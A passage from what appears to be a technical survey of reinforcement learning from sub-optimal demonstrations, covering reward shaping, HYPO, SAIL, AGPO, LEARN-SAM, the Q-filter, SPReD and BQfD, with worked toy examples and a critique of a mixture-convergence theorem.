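A bonus that isn't carefully designed can change which policy is best by favouring false actions or longer episodes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can do the latter. In the corridor, with a bonus of 0.2 for each step between demonstrated cells, pacing back and forth forever would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking out by the right exit would be worth only 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.19, bonuses included.

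Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An engineer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these terms over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last is zero, every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so their ranking stays the same. Individual steps round a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

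Suppose someone uses demonstrations of the left exit to assign potentials of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 to cells 1, 2 and 3 of the corridor. Leaving by the left exit now returns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Walking right produces shaping rewards of −0.32, −0.2 and 0, so its return is −0.32 − 0.18 + 0.81 = 0.31. Both returns have dropped by 0.5, so the right exit is still better by 0.31.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. Without this rule, the left exit could have a potential of 1 because every recording finishes there, and leaving by it would return 0.9 and become the best policy. According to the same paper, the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training.

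The guarantee does not cover learning speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) observes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by directing exploration away from useful states. Even a good potential can't remove a local optimum. For an agent that always walks left, stepping right from cell 1 and then turning back has a shaped return of −0.32 + 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.095. Leaving at once has a shaped return of 0, so the advantage of stepping right is −0.095, the same as without shaping. Shaping lowers the value of a state and of every action in it by the same amount, so it never changes an advantage. An agent that follows the exact policy gradient therefore behaves the same with or without shaping.

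In practice, agents estimate these quantities, and shaping can help them do so. For an agent that keeps a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the table's starting values. It therefore resembles value warm-start, with similar strengths and risks. In *Fill in the Blanks*, which uses demonstrations to supply initial value estimates, a single successful demonstration was enough to solve the sparse-reward test task. Sub-optimal demonstrations slowed learning on HalfCheetah and slightly lowered the final return on LunarLander, but still made it possible to learn both tasks.

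The standard potential assigns values to states, whereas a demonstration mostly shows which actions to take. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier method that gives high potential to state-action pairs near the demonstrated ones. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a general technique for turning arbitrary advice into potentials over state-action pairs can still change which policy is optimal. One remedy, called PIES, reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, which is another form of annealing.

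Two recent methods use the states in the demonstrations and largely ignore the actions. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with experts whose controls were more limited than the robot's. It rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal, whatever actions it takes, and extends its estimates of closeness to states the expert never visited. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) sets the agent intermediate goals from the demonstrations, chosen to match its current ability, but has to start episodes from the demonstrated initial states. Both methods can bypass a clumsy route, but if every demonstration ends at the left exit, the goals lead there too.

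### Moving the target

A method can also move the point it pulls the agent towards, instead of weakening the pull. In the example with return −(x − 1)², suppose the penalty is L(x − g)², where g starts at the expert's position, 0. With L = 1, training settles at x = 0.5. If g then moves to 0.5, the next round settles at 0.75 and the one after at 0.875. The distance to the best position, x = 1, halves each round even though L stays at 1.

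Yang, Yu and colleagues apply this idea in HYPO (*Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, 2023). They train a second policy, the guider, by cloning. It mainly copies the demonstrations at first, and copies more of the agent's own experience as training goes on. The agent trains with PPO plus a KL penalty for differing from the guider, and the weight of that penalty falls over time. A discriminator determines how much each example counts. It treats the agent's experience as a mixture of expert-like and other behaviour, in which the expert-like share grows.

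Their first theoretical result shows that staying close to the guider helps if the expert's actions are better than the agent's. The second covers an agent that has overtaken the expert, but it only bounds how far the return can fall when the policy changes and doesn't guarantee that the agent will improve. The guider also gives more weight to the agent's behaviour when that behaviour looks like the expert's, so the guider may be slow to adopt a very different route that earns more.

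HYPO beat four other learning methods on sparse-reward robot tasks. The most informative comparison is with LOGO, which gradually loosens the agent's tie to the expert but keeps the expert fixed. LOGO did better than the other three methods but improved more slowly than HYPO late in training. This suggests that changing the expert during training helps beyond gradually loosening the tie, although the two methods differ in other ways.

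Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, replace the demonstrations with the agent's own better episodes. Their method, SAIL (self-adaptive imitation learning), works as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations in a teacher buffer and the agent's experience in another.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the two buffers apart, and reward the agent for behaviour that is common in the teacher buffer and rare in its own past.
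3. Whenever an episode earns more than the worst one in the teacher buffer, add it there, so that good episodes gradually replace the demonstrations.

SAIL trains the agent only on the discriminator's reward and uses the true reward only to choose which episodes to copy. On four simulated robots that received a reward only at the end of each episode, it surpassed a single imperfect demonstration and came close to the best known performance.

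Zhu, Lin and colleagues also ran SAIL without updating the teacher buffer, and the agent's return stayed at the demonstrator's level. This is unusually direct evidence that a fixed target can limit an agent's return. But the true reward enters SAIL only through that buffer, so freezing it turns SAIL into pure imitation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent trained on the true reward plus a fixed imitation bonus would also stay at the demonstrator's level.

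SAIL also depends on luck, because the agent must find an episode better than the demonstrations before it can copy it. In the corridor, a single walk to the right exit would beat every demonstration of the left exit and enter the buffer. In a long task with a systematically wrong expert, the agent may never find a better episode. If rewards are noisy, a poor policy's luckiest episodes can also enter the buffer.

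AGPO, by Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Guided Policy Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, is designed for demonstrations of mixed quality without labels. It uses two anomaly detectors, programs that rate how unusual an example is from 0 to 1. One (A_d) compares the agent's state-action pair with the demonstrations, and the other (A_q) compares the next state with those the agent has already visited. The bonus is

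B = A_q(s′) × [1 − A_d(s, a)]

so it is large when the agent does what a demonstrator did and ends up somewhere new. If A_d is 0.1, the bonus is 0.72 for reaching a state with a novelty of 0.8 and 0.09 once that novelty has dropped to 0.1. The bonus for a false action therefore fades as its consequences become familiar, which the POfD bonus does not do.

AGPO assumes that novel states tend to be good ones. This assumption suited the tests, where the weak demonstrators were mostly agents with little training. On Walker2d, the worst demonstrator's recordings lasted about 140 steps on average, compared with 1,000 for the best, so an agent would rarely have reached the later states of the good recordings. If mistakes led to unusual states, such as a rare kind of crash, AGPO would favour the bad demonstrations.

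In the main tests, about a quarter of the demonstrations were good. AGPO came close to the best demonstrator on four tasks and exceeded it on Hopper and Swimmer. POfD did worse than PPO without demonstrations in most environments. It also did much worse in the HYPO and SAIL papers than its original results suggest. Jing and colleagues measured 32 for POfD on Hopper, where Kang and colleagues had reported 3,652. All four groups that found POfD weak were promoting rival methods and may have tuned it less carefully, but the size of the gap suggests that POfD is at least sensitive to its settings.

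### Assumptions and signs of failure

Nearly all these methods need an expert who is better than an untrained agent, and Kang and colleagues, HYPO and SAIL state this assumption. The methods differ in their other requirements and in how they fail.

| Method | What else it needs | Likely sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty or POfD bonus | A weight small enough for better actions to outweigh it | The return levels off at or above the expert's, and rises when the term is removed |
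| Annealed penalty | Enough experience of alternatives before the weight reaches zero | The return stays flat after the weight reaches zero |
| Growing tolerance | A starting limit that is neither too tight nor too loose | The return is flat while the limit binds (too tight), or the limit never binds and learning is as slow as without demonstrations (too loose) |
| Potential-based shaping | Zero potential at the end of episodes, and potentials that point roughly the right way | Learning is slower than without shaping |
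| HYPO | Agent behaviour worth copying into the guider | Agent and guider become nearly identical while the return is still poor |
| SAIL | Occasional episodes better than the demonstrations | No new episodes enter the teacher buffer |
| AGPO | Some good demonstrations, and novelty that goes with quality | The agent keeps collecting bonuses while the true return stays flat |

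## Trusting the expert in some states and not in others

A sub-optimal expert is rarely wrong everywhere, so any weight or penalty that is the same in every state is a compromise. The trap in the two-step task, for example, depends on the expert having the same weight in both states. To vary the expert's influence by state, the agent has to learn where the expert is good. Most methods rely on the agent's own value estimates for this, which can be wrong for much of training.

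### Fading the expert out away from its data

The policy ensemble in LEARN-SAM starts with something simpler than value estimates. Wang and Liu multiply the expert weight by a number λ(s) between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the agent moves away from the demonstrated states:

π(a|s) = (1 − λ(s)·w) · π_L(a|s) + λ(s)·w · π_E(a|s)

λ(s) = exp(−h · distance from s to the demonstrated states)

Distance in each dimension is measured relative to how much the demonstrated states vary in it, and h sets how fast the expert's influence fades with distance. With h = 1 and w = 0.5, the expert chooses 50% of the actions in a demonstrated state, 18% one unit away and 2.5% three units away, and the learner chooses the rest.

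State 2 of the two-step task never appears in the demonstrations. If it is far enough from state 1 for λ to be practically zero, the learner has full control there and the expected return becomes

J = 0.6(1 − v·p1) + v·p1·p2

where v is now the learner's share in state 1. The slopes for v and p1 are p1(p2 − 0.6) and v(p2 − 0.6), so both turn positive once p2 exceeds 0.6, however small v is. With a single weight for both states, the slope for v could never be positive below v = 0.3.

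The learner still has to reach p2 = 0.6 before v or p1 falls to zero. If training moves the three probabilities directly, with exact gradients and equal step sizes, then v² − (0.6 − p2)² stays constant, and so does the same expression with p1 in place of v. The agent therefore escapes if v and p1 both start above 0.6 − p2. With a single weight, the agent got stuck at 0.6 when it started from v = p1 = p2 = 0.5. Here, v has dropped only to 0.49 by the time p2 reaches 0.6, and the return then climbs to 1. The agent also escapes if v starts at 0.2. If v starts at 0.05, the expert takes over state 1 completely while p2 is still 0.51, so the agent can still get stuck, but from fewer starting points than with a single weight.

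λ needs no reward, so it works from the first episode. But it measures only whether there are data nearby, so a wrong action in a demonstrated state keeps its full weight. Distance can also be misleading. A robot on the wrong side of a thin wall is close to the demonstrated states, but the demonstrated action may be useless there.

### Splitting and merging the advice

To deal with false actions in demonstrated states, Wang and Liu add a split-and-merge mechanism, the SAM in the method's name. Each round of training works as follows:

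1. The mixture plays some episodes, and the program estimates the value V(s) of each state and the advantage A(s, a) of each action under the mixture.
2. The program gives each expert a score in each state, ψ(s) = Σ π_E(a|s) · A(s, a) / |V(s)|, where the sum runs over actions. The score is positive if the expert's choices are better than the mixture's average.
3. In the split, the score determines how much of the expert's advice in that state counts as helpful and how much as unhelpful.
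4. In the merge, the program combines the helpful parts of all the experts into one new expert and the unhelpful parts into another.
5. TRPO updates the learner and the weights of the new experts.

Category k's share of the split is proportional to exp(−c · |ψ(s) − b_k|), where ψ(s) is the score in state s and b_k is a typical score for that category. Wang and Liu set c to 4 and tuned the b values for each task. If b is 0.5 for helpful advice and −0.5 for unhelpful advice, a score of 0 splits the advice evenly between the two categories.

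In state 2 of the two-step task, the clone's action has zero value, so its score is −1 and only 2% of its advice counts as helpful. The split can therefore remove the expert there even without λ, once the agent has visited state 2 often enough to estimate its value.

The false exit in state 1 is harder to detect. With a single expert weight and v = p1 = p2 = 0.5, the mixture's return is 0.5125, while stopping is worth 0.6. The score is therefore 0.0875/0.5125 = 0.17, and about 80% of this bad advice counts as helpful. If the learner controls state 2 and p2 has risen to 0.9, the return is 0.675. The score is then −0.075/0.675 = −0.11, and the helpful share drops to 29%.

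With the learner in control of state 2, the score changes sign exactly when p2 passes 0.6, which is also when the ordinary gradient starts to favour going on. This is because, with one expert, the numerator of the score is the learner's share times Q_E(s) − Q_L(s), the same difference that drives w in the plain mixture. The split improves on the mixture by making this comparison separately in each state, but it adds no information about the false exit. The false action still gets a good score while the learner is bad at what comes after the right action.

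Dividing by |V(s)| can also magnify errors in the advantage when rewards are sparse, because early values are close to zero. With a value of 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the advantage changes the score by 10.

### What the invariance result covers

Wang and Liu prove that the split and merge leave the mixture's action probabilities unchanged. For example, if a single expert has a weight of 0.4 in some state and 80% of its advice there is helpful, the two new experts get weights of 0.32 and 0.08, which add up to 0.4. Wang and Liu present this result as a theoretical guarantee that policy gradient training converges.

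The result shows that regrouping the experts can't undo what the agent has learned, but not that training converges to a good policy, since a mixture at a local optimum is still at one after regrouping. The result also applies to one state at a time. The new weights depend on how helpful the expert is in each state, but the algorithm lists them as ordinary parameters for TRPO to update, and the paper doesn't explain how one set of weights can match every state.

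In their experiments, Wang and Liu dropped the unhelpful part to speed up learning. They acknowledge that this breaks the invariance, but argue that it does little harm because the unhelpful share tends towards zero anyway. Dropping it also lets the split change actions immediately, whereas an exactly invariant regrouping changes none until later updates move the new weights apart.

### LEARN-SAM's results

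Wang and Liu ran each method ten times on their six control tasks, all with sparse rewards. The table compares LEARN-SAM with the best of the five other methods on each measure. MMD-IL follows the expert near the demonstrated states and learns from reward elsewhere.

| Task | Demonstration's return | LEARN-SAM, final return | Best other method, final return | LEARN-SAM, million steps to match demonstration | Fastest other method, million steps |
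|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoublePendulum | 2,936 | 8,471 | 8,645 (shaping) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Reacher | −13.9 | −5.2 | −5.7 (shaping) | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Walker2d | 2,333 | 3,356 | 3,542 (pre-training) | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,490 | 2,114 | 2,183 (POfD) | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| Ant | 2,002 | 2,537 | 2,381 (POfD) | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| Humanoid | 3,571 | 5,044 | 5,316 (MMD-IL) | 5.92 | 8.02 |

LEARN-SAM matched the demonstration's return fastest on every task, taking 18% to 43% fewer steps than the next fastest method. It had the best final return only on Reacher and Ant. Its shortfalls on DoublePendulum and HalfCheetah are small compared with the variation between runs. On Humanoid, its final return was no better than the 5,030 that TRPO reached without any demonstration. Wang and Liu tuned h and the b values on each task for fast learning, which may account for some of the speed.

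The tests provide little evidence about systematic error, because Wang and Liu produced each task's single demonstration by adding random noise to the actions of a well-trained expert. The merge is mainly meant to combine experts, which they could not test with only one.

Wang and Liu say that λ matters more than the split and merge, but they don't report a run with only one of the two, or with neither, so their experiments don't separate the effects. MMD-IL also limits the expert to familiar states, but by a fixed rule instead of a trained weight. It ended below the demonstration on five of the six tasks, so distance alone is probably not enough.

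They varied the amount of demonstration data only on Ant, where LEARN-SAM outperformed pre-training and POfD across the range from 100 to 2,000 demonstrated steps. They say that with plenty of good demonstrations, it isn't necessarily faster than methods that assume a perfect expert.

### The Q-filter

The agent can also act entirely on its own and use value estimates to decide which demonstrated actions to copy. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, proposed the best-known method of this kind, the Q-filter. The agent trains on reward, and the program adds a cloning loss for the demonstrated states:

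loss = Σ ‖π(s) − a_E‖² · 1[Q(s, a_E) > Q(s, π(s))]

Here π(s) is the agent's own action, a_E is the demonstrated action, and Q is an action's return as estimated by a critic network. The last factor is 1 if Q is higher for the demonstrated action than for the agent's, and 0 otherwise. This factor stops the loss from pulling the agent back to the expert's action in a given state once the agent has found a better one, so nobody has to choose a schedule for phasing the loss out.

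Suppose the agent in the corridor always walks left, the expert walks right, and the critic is accurate for the agent's current policy. In cell 1, leaving by the left exit is worth 0.5, while stepping right is worth only 0.405 because the agent would then turn back. The filter rejects the correct action there and also in cell 2, where stepping right is worth 0.36 and stepping left 0.45. It accepts the demonstrated step only in cell 3, where stepping right earns 1 immediately. Once the agent has copied the step in cell 3, stepping right from cell 2 is worth 0.9 and passes the filter. After the agent copies that step too, stepping right from cell 1 is worth 0.81 and also passes. The agent learns the demonstrated route from the end backwards, which could be slow in a long task.

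The filter can also let false actions through. In the two-step task, an agent with p2 = 0.5 has an expected return of 0.5 if it goes on and 0.6 if it stops. The filter therefore accepts the expert's false exit and pulls the agent towards it until p2 exceeds 0.6.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 100 human demonstrations per task. Their agent stacked three blocks successfully 99% of the time when it was rewarded only for the finished tower, compared with 1% for cloning, with or without further training on reward. Removing the filter slowed learning on this task.

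On taller towers the filter gave mixed results. Nair and colleagues suggest that the agent relied less on the demonstrations there because it got a reward for each block. Another possibility is that the filter switched off the demonstrations while the agent still needed them. Without the cloning loss, the agent placed one block and then paused, since trying to place another might knock over the tower. The cloning loss pushed it to continue. But for an agent that is still clumsy, pausing does have a higher value than continuing, so the filter may have removed that push. The evidence on taller towers is thin, with two training runs for four or five blocks and one for six.

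### Weighting by confidence

The Q-filter treats a tiny difference between two uncertain estimates as decisive. SPReD, the uncertainty-based method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the 0 or 1 in the cloning loss with a weight that can take any value in between. It trains an ensemble of ten critics, each of which estimates the value of the demonstrated action and of the agent's own. One version, SPReD-P, uses the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

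p = Φ( A / √(σ_E² + σ_own²) )

where A is the difference between the two average estimates, the σs are the standard deviations across critics, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, SPReD-E, uses

p = e^(A/β) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1

where β is ten times the average interquartile range of the estimates. The table shows the weights when both sets of estimates are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

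| Lead of demonstrated action, A | Standard deviation | Q-filter | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| −0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| +0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| −0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the critics disagree widely, a small change in their estimates switches the Q-filter from full imitation to none but hardly affects SPReD-P. With this much disagreement, SPReD-P copies all demonstrated actions, including false ones, at about half strength, while SPReD-E copies almost nothing until the demonstrated action's estimated advantage over the learner's is large compared with the disagreement.

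Zhu and colleagues prove that smooth weights make the cloning gradient less variable. Their proof treats the Q-filter's decision as a random draw that equals 1 with probability p. For a demonstration with gradient g, the draw adds a variance of g²·p(1 − p), which the smooth weight avoids. Treating the decision as random is reasonable for a single critic, whose errors are partly random, but a real Q-filter doesn't draw at random. If two demonstrations have equal gradients and both pass the filter, it gives them the same weight, while smooth weights of 0.6 and 0.9 would introduce variation. The proof also covers only SPReD-P, but in a pushing task they measured lower gradient variance for both versions of SPReD.

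### How SPReD performed

After 10 million steps on a task in which a robot arm stacks two blocks, SPReD-E succeeded in 92.0% of trials and SPReD-P in 84.0%. RLPD, which also uses ten critics and keeps training on the demonstrations, reached 6.4%, and the Q-filter 4.8%. A Q-filter that averaged ten critics was the best alternative, at 14.4%. Zhu and colleagues' headline figure of a 14-fold improvement compares SPReD-E with RLPD, while its improvement over the averaged Q-filter was about sixfold.

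All the demonstrations in this task succeeded, so we can learn little from the result about sub-optimal experts. SPReD-E still had a clear lead, though a much smaller one, in a pick-and-place task where only 49% of the demonstrations succeeded. It reached 88.8% after a million steps, compared with 68.8% for the averaged Q-filter and 60.8% for the ordinary one.

In a harsher test, Zhu and colleagues mixed one expert recording with 99 recordings of random movement. The Q-filter did worse than an agent without demonstrations, while both versions of SPReD still learned well. SPReD-P's weights started near 0.5, began to separate after about a million steps, and mostly ended near zero. In a separate test, they corrupted the rewards in the pushing task, for instance by reporting a tenth of failures as successes. SPReD still learned, but the ordinary Q-filter did not.

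They also tested the smooth weights and the larger ensemble separately on the pick-and-place task:

| Method | Critics | Success after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-filter | Standard | 60.8% |
| Q-filter, averaged estimates | 10 | 68.8% |
| SPReD-P | 2 | 77.6% |
| SPReD-P | 10 | 83.2% |
| SPReD-E | 2 | 15.2% |
| SPReD-E | 10 | 88.8% |

For SPReD-P, the smooth weights mattered more than the number of critics, but SPReD-E needs the larger ensemble. With two critics, its reported average and spread are possible only if one of the five runs reached 76% and the other four failed completely.

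These experiments test random error, because Zhu and colleagues degraded the demonstrations by adding noise or mixing in random movement. Confidence weighting may not help when the demonstrated action is systematically wrong. In the two-step task at p2 = 0.5, accurate critics would all estimate that stopping is better by 0.1. If both standard deviations fell from 0.1 to 0.05, SPReD-P's weight on the false exit would rise from 0.76 to 0.92. Disagreement between critics measures uncertainty about the current policy, not how much better a future policy could be.

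### Whether smooth weights are better

Other researchers have also had trouble with the Q-filter's yes/no decision. *SCAPE* (2021), which uses the filter to train a robot from sub-optimal data, reports that the filter tends to make the gradients oscillate and can prevent convergence. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) tried the filter in place of an imitation weight that shrank on a preset schedule, and every result got worse. The paper attributes this to the filter's abrupt switching and the critic's early errors. So a fixed schedule can work better than a state-by-state filter when the critic is inaccurate.

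The Q-filter did better in an independent test. In *APC-RL*, Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026) gave several methods recordings of a mediocre human driver in a car-racing game. The Q-filter reached the best return after about 100,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for an agent without demonstrations and about 30,000 for their own method. The imperfect data slowed the Q-filter less than it slowed unfiltered imitation. In a maze where the demonstrations led to the wrong goal, the Q-filter avoided the near-total failure of plain imitation but learned slowly, which they attribute partly to its reliance on accurate value estimates.

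A simple compromise is to add a tolerance. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023), the agent copies a demonstrated action unless its estimated value is more than a fraction ε below that of the agent's own action. In the corridor, a tolerance of 20% would let the agent copy the correct step from cell 1 straight away, because 0.405 is above 0.8 × 0.5. The same tolerance would also let the agent keep copying any false action that loses less than 20%.

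Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, argue for keeping the hard choice, in which the agent imitates either its own action or a recorded one, whichever has the higher estimated value. They object that a soft weight keeps pulling the agent towards recorded actions after it has learned better ones. This objection applies to SPReD-P, which gives a slightly worse demonstrated action a weight of 0.44 when the critics' estimates are uncertain. It does not apply to SPReD-E, whose weight is zero as soon as the demonstrated action's estimated value falls below that of the agent's own action.

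On a real robot inserting a USB plug, their best version reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while an established method needed about five hours. But they also changed the critic and had the robot plan several actions at a time, and they haven't yet published the comparisons that would isolate the effect of the hard choice. They acknowledge that early critic errors can still select the wrong target.

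### Judging actions by what followed them

Wang and Wang's critic may matter as much as their selection rule. It learns from the return that actually followed each action in the recorded episodes, rather than estimating the return the current policy would get. In the corridor, a recording of the walk to the right exit has a return of 0.81 from cell 1, so the critic immediately gives the correct first step a higher value than the left exit, even if the agent would still turn back.

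The drawback is that old failures stay in the average. Suppose the agent in the two-step task chose correctly in half of its first 100 visits to state 2 and now does so 90% of the time. It needs about 33 more visits before the average return from going on reaches 0.6, although its current policy already earns 0.9 there.

One can also compare whole episodes instead of individual actions. *Accelerating Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations via Policy Constraints and Q-Ensemble* (2023) does this with a buffer much like SAIL's, which gradually fills with the agent's own better episodes. It adds a critic ensemble to limit errors in the value estimates. On four simulated robots, it outperformed the methods it was compared with after 150,000 steps, including with imperfect demonstrations. A complete episode's return can't make the false exit look better than a successful trip through state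 2. As with SAIL, though, the agent has to make that trip first, and any mistakes in a good episode also enter the buffer.

### Trusting the expert less with experience

In *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022) criticise the Q-filter because its value estimates are unreliable and keep changing. Their method, BQfD, relies instead on how much experience the agent has. It assumes the expert picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(η·q(s, a)), where q is the action's value under the best policy and η measures the expert's skill. Such an expert makes mistakes, but is less likely to make those that lose more value.

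A demonstrated action is then evidence about the true values, and Bayes' rule determines how far it should shift the agent's estimates. In the version for neural networks, the program adds a bonus to the training target of each demonstrated action:

bonus = η · u(n) · [1 − π(a_E|s)]

where π is a softmax of ηQ, and u(n) stands for the agent's uncertainty after n visits. The bonus is large if the agent's values make the expert's choice surprising, and it shrinks as the agent gains experience. Che and colleagues approximate u(n) by (β² + 4n)/(β + n)², where β is a constant. With η = 3, β = 10 and two actions that look equally good, the bonus is 1.5 at first, 0.06 after 100 visits and 0.006 after 1,000. The two exits in the corridor differ by 0.31, so a bonus of 0.06 could no longer hide the difference. DQfD's margin loss has no such decay.

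Che and colleagues tested this with an expert who was systematically wrong. In a chain of 50 steps, the only demonstration went all the way to the right, where the agent found either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. With the treasure, BQfD and DQfD both learned the best policy almost immediately. With the bomb, DQfD failed badly, while BQfD learned to avoid it, though the misleading demonstration slowed it down.

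BQfD had the highest average score in four of six Atari games, using one human recording per game. Each result averages only three runs, and the differences are often smaller than the variation. On VideoPinball, for example, BQfD scored 30,668 ± 18,772 and DQfD 17,235 ± 15,906.

A false action is easier for the agent to recognize when it leads to the bomb than when it leads to an exit with a reasonably good reward. An agent that follows the expert to the bomb gets a penalty and learns that the advice was bad, but if it follows the expert to the left exit, it gets the 0.5 it expected every time. The bonus for that exit will fade with repeated visits, but the agent will switch only if it also explores the rest of the corridor often enough to discover that the right exit is better.

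## Deciding whether the expert or the learner acts

With the Q-filter and SPReD, the learner takes every action and the expert only supplies examples. Other methods, such as the policy ensemble, let the expert act during training, so they have to decide when the expert acts and when the learner does. These methods need an expert that can choose an action in any state, such as a clone or an existing controller, rather than just recordings.

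### Every step or every episode

Suppose the ensemble in the two-step task draws the learner or the expert once per episode instead of at every step. As noted earlier, a learner that goes on to state 2 then keeps control there. The expected return becomes

J = 0.6 + v·p1·(p2 − 0.6)

For a given learner, this is a straight line in v, which rises once p2 exceeds 0.6. The difference is large for a perfect learner:

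| Learner's share v | Return, draw at every step | Return, draw once per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Drawing once per episode stops the expert from interrupting a good learner. The formula is the same as with distance-based weights that remove the expert from state 2, and the method has the same weakness. A learner that is still bad and starts with too little control can lose all of it before p2 reaches 0.6.

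The drawback is that the expert no longer carries the learner to distant states. Imagine a task that takes eleven correct steps in a row, with two actions to choose from at each. The expert gets the first ten right and always fails the last, while the untrained learner picks at random. With equal shares of control, the chance of success in an episode is:

- 1 in 4,096 with one draw per episode, because the learner has to manage all eleven steps alone.
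- 1 in 71 with a draw at every step, because the agent gets each of the first ten steps right 75% of the time and the last one 25% of the time.
- 1 in 11 if the expert always starts and hands over for good at a random step.

The handover works well here because the expert's mistake comes at the end. In the two-step task, the expert makes its mistake at the beginning and ends the episode before the learner can act.

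Drawing a policy at every step can also be the right choice in itself, when the policies correct for each other's errors. Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2021), in *Improper Reinforcement Learning with Gradient-based Policy Optimization*, balanced a pole on a moving cart with two controllers whose errors were equal and opposite. The pole fell within 500 steps in 38 of 100 trials with one controller and in 46 with the other. When they drew between the two at every step with roughly even odds, it fell in only 8. Drawing a controller once per episode would have given about 42 falls.

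Another example is a server that handles one packet at a time from two queues, each of which receives a new packet in 49% of time slots. One controller serves only the left queue and the other only the right. Choosing between them at random in every slot serves each queue half the time, which is just enough to keep up with the arriving packets. If one controller stays in control, the queue it doesn't serve grows without limit.

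The same paper gives an example in which mixing two controllers at every step earns less than choosing one for the whole episode. The agent needs two successes in a row to earn a reward r. One controller succeeds at each step with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, so alone they earn r/16 and 9r/16 on average. Choosing between them with equal probability once per episode earns the average of the two, 5r/16, but choosing again at every step earns only 1/2 × 1/2 × r = 4r/16. The return is therefore not a concave function of the mixing weights, so a point where its slope is zero is not guaranteed to be the best one.

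Losing the guarantee does no harm in this example. If the better controller has weight x, the return is (1/4 + x/2)²·r, which increases with x up to x = 1. So non-concavity alone doesn't make an agent get stuck, and the two-step task must differ from this example in some other way.

### When training the weights finds the best mixture

Zaki and colleagues also prove a result that seems to rule the trap out. If gradient ascent trains the softmax weights of M fixed controllers, then after t updates the return falls short of the best mixture by at most

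(1/t) · M · C · (7γ² + 4γ + 5) / (c²(1 − γ)³)

Here c is the smallest weight that any controller in the best mixture has during training, and C depends on how well the starting states cover the task. An expert and a fully trained learner are two fixed controllers, so the theorem should apply to them.

The theorem requires exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, some chance of starting in every state, and c above zero. The appendix adds a condition that the theorem's statement leaves out. For any state and any mixture the agent might currently be using, letting the best mixture choose the controller for one step and then returning to the current mixture must not lower the expected return.

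The two-step task with p1 = p2 = 1 breaks this condition. The best mixture is the learner alone. In state 2 the learner earns 1 and the current mixture earns v, so the learner's advantage is 1 − v, which is never negative. In state 1 the learner goes on, and the agent can then expect v, because the learner has to win control a second time. The mixture's own return from state 1 is 0.6(1 − v) + v². The learner's advantage there is

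v − 0.6(1 − v) − v² = (1 − v)(v − 0.6)

which is negative whenever v is below 0.6.

At v = 0.3 the advantage is −0.21 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2. The agent reaches state 2 in 30% of episodes, so state 2 contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the slope, which cancels the −0.21 from state 1. Gradient ascent that starts at v = 0.3 therefore stays there with a return of 0.51, although the learner alone would get 1. This point is the bottom of the dip in the table, so a small change in v in either direction would raise the return.

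Starting some episodes in state 2 doesn't fix the theorem. If one episode in ten starts there, the slope is zero at v ≈ 0.24 instead. The weight stays at 0.24, so c is positive and every condition in the theorem's statement holds, but the shortfall never shrinks. The theorem also requires a discount factor below 1, but a factor close to 1 barely changes these numbers. The stationary point disappears only when more than 3/8 of episodes start in state 2.

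The initial weights therefore determine the outcome. The algorithm starts with equal weights, so with one expert and one perfect learner, the learner's weight v starts at 0.5 and rises to 1. With three identical experts, v starts at 0.25 and falls towards zero. Adding clones of demonstrators who share a mistake can therefore cause the ensemble to get stuck when it otherwise would not.

The condition always holds in tasks with a single state. For these tasks, Zaki and colleagues also prove that if all the weights start equal, the best controller's weight never drops below its starting value. The condition also holds in the example with two successes in a row, because the better controller is better at both steps whatever the mixture does next.

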